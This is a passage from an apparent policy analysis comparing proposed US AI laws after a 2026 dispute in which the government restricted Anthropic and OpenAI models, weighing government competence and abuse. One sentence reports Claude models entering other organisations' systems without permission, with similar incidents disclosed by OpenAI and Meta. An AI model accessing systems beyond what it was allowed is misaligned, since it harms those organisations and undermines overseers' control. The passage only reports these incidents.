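| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Formalises the administration's existing approach | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

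The FRONTIER Act is the closest to what Ball and Hadfield want. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version, under which the government would license and oversee the independent testers. That version would also have overridden state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

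SAFE AI goes the furthest. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and it would let CAISI require human oversight of AI research, much like the speed limit Amodei asked for. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, so for over a year the government would have much of its new power without the standards meant to guide it.

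All three bills put the new regulator in the department that imposed the Fable controls. A regulator created by Congress normally has to give reasons that a court can review, which would be a large improvement on what happened in June. But American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on court review. Unless Congress changes that, an administration could get around its own regulator by calling a restriction an export control. The Center for American Progress anticipates this problem by proposing safeguards that would apply whatever legal authority the government uses.

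### Competence, abuse and a single administration

The Fable episode gives mild reason to doubt the government's competence. If Anthropic's account is right, officials shut down two models over a capability that weaker models already had, and the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards. The companies did worse in some respects. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Neither record is much evidence of whether a government could build a superintelligence and keep it under control, as Aschenbrenner's project would require, because that is far harder than deciding whether to release somebody else's model.

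The evidence of abuse is stronger. A federal judge heard both sides and found that the government had punished a company for its speech. The export controls are harder to interpret, because the government also limited OpenAI, which was not in a dispute with the Pentagon, and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have legitimately done something similar, but worries that a president could give one party's campaign early access to a new model, or delay a competitor of a company his family has invested in. Nothing suggests that either has happened, but a secret framework would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

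A different president might have had no feud with Anthropic and published the framework, so Trump's conduct does not show that every government would misuse control of AI. Good conduct by a fair-minded president would not show that the power was safe either. Congress would be writing rules for future presidents, so the bills should be judged partly by what the least trustworthy of them could do.

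Other institutions could also still oppose the administration during the disputes of 2026. Anthropic sued, kept its other customers and published its own account of the jailbreak. Democrats won control of Congress in November and planned hearings. No administration has yet had AI that could replace the soldiers and officials it depends on.
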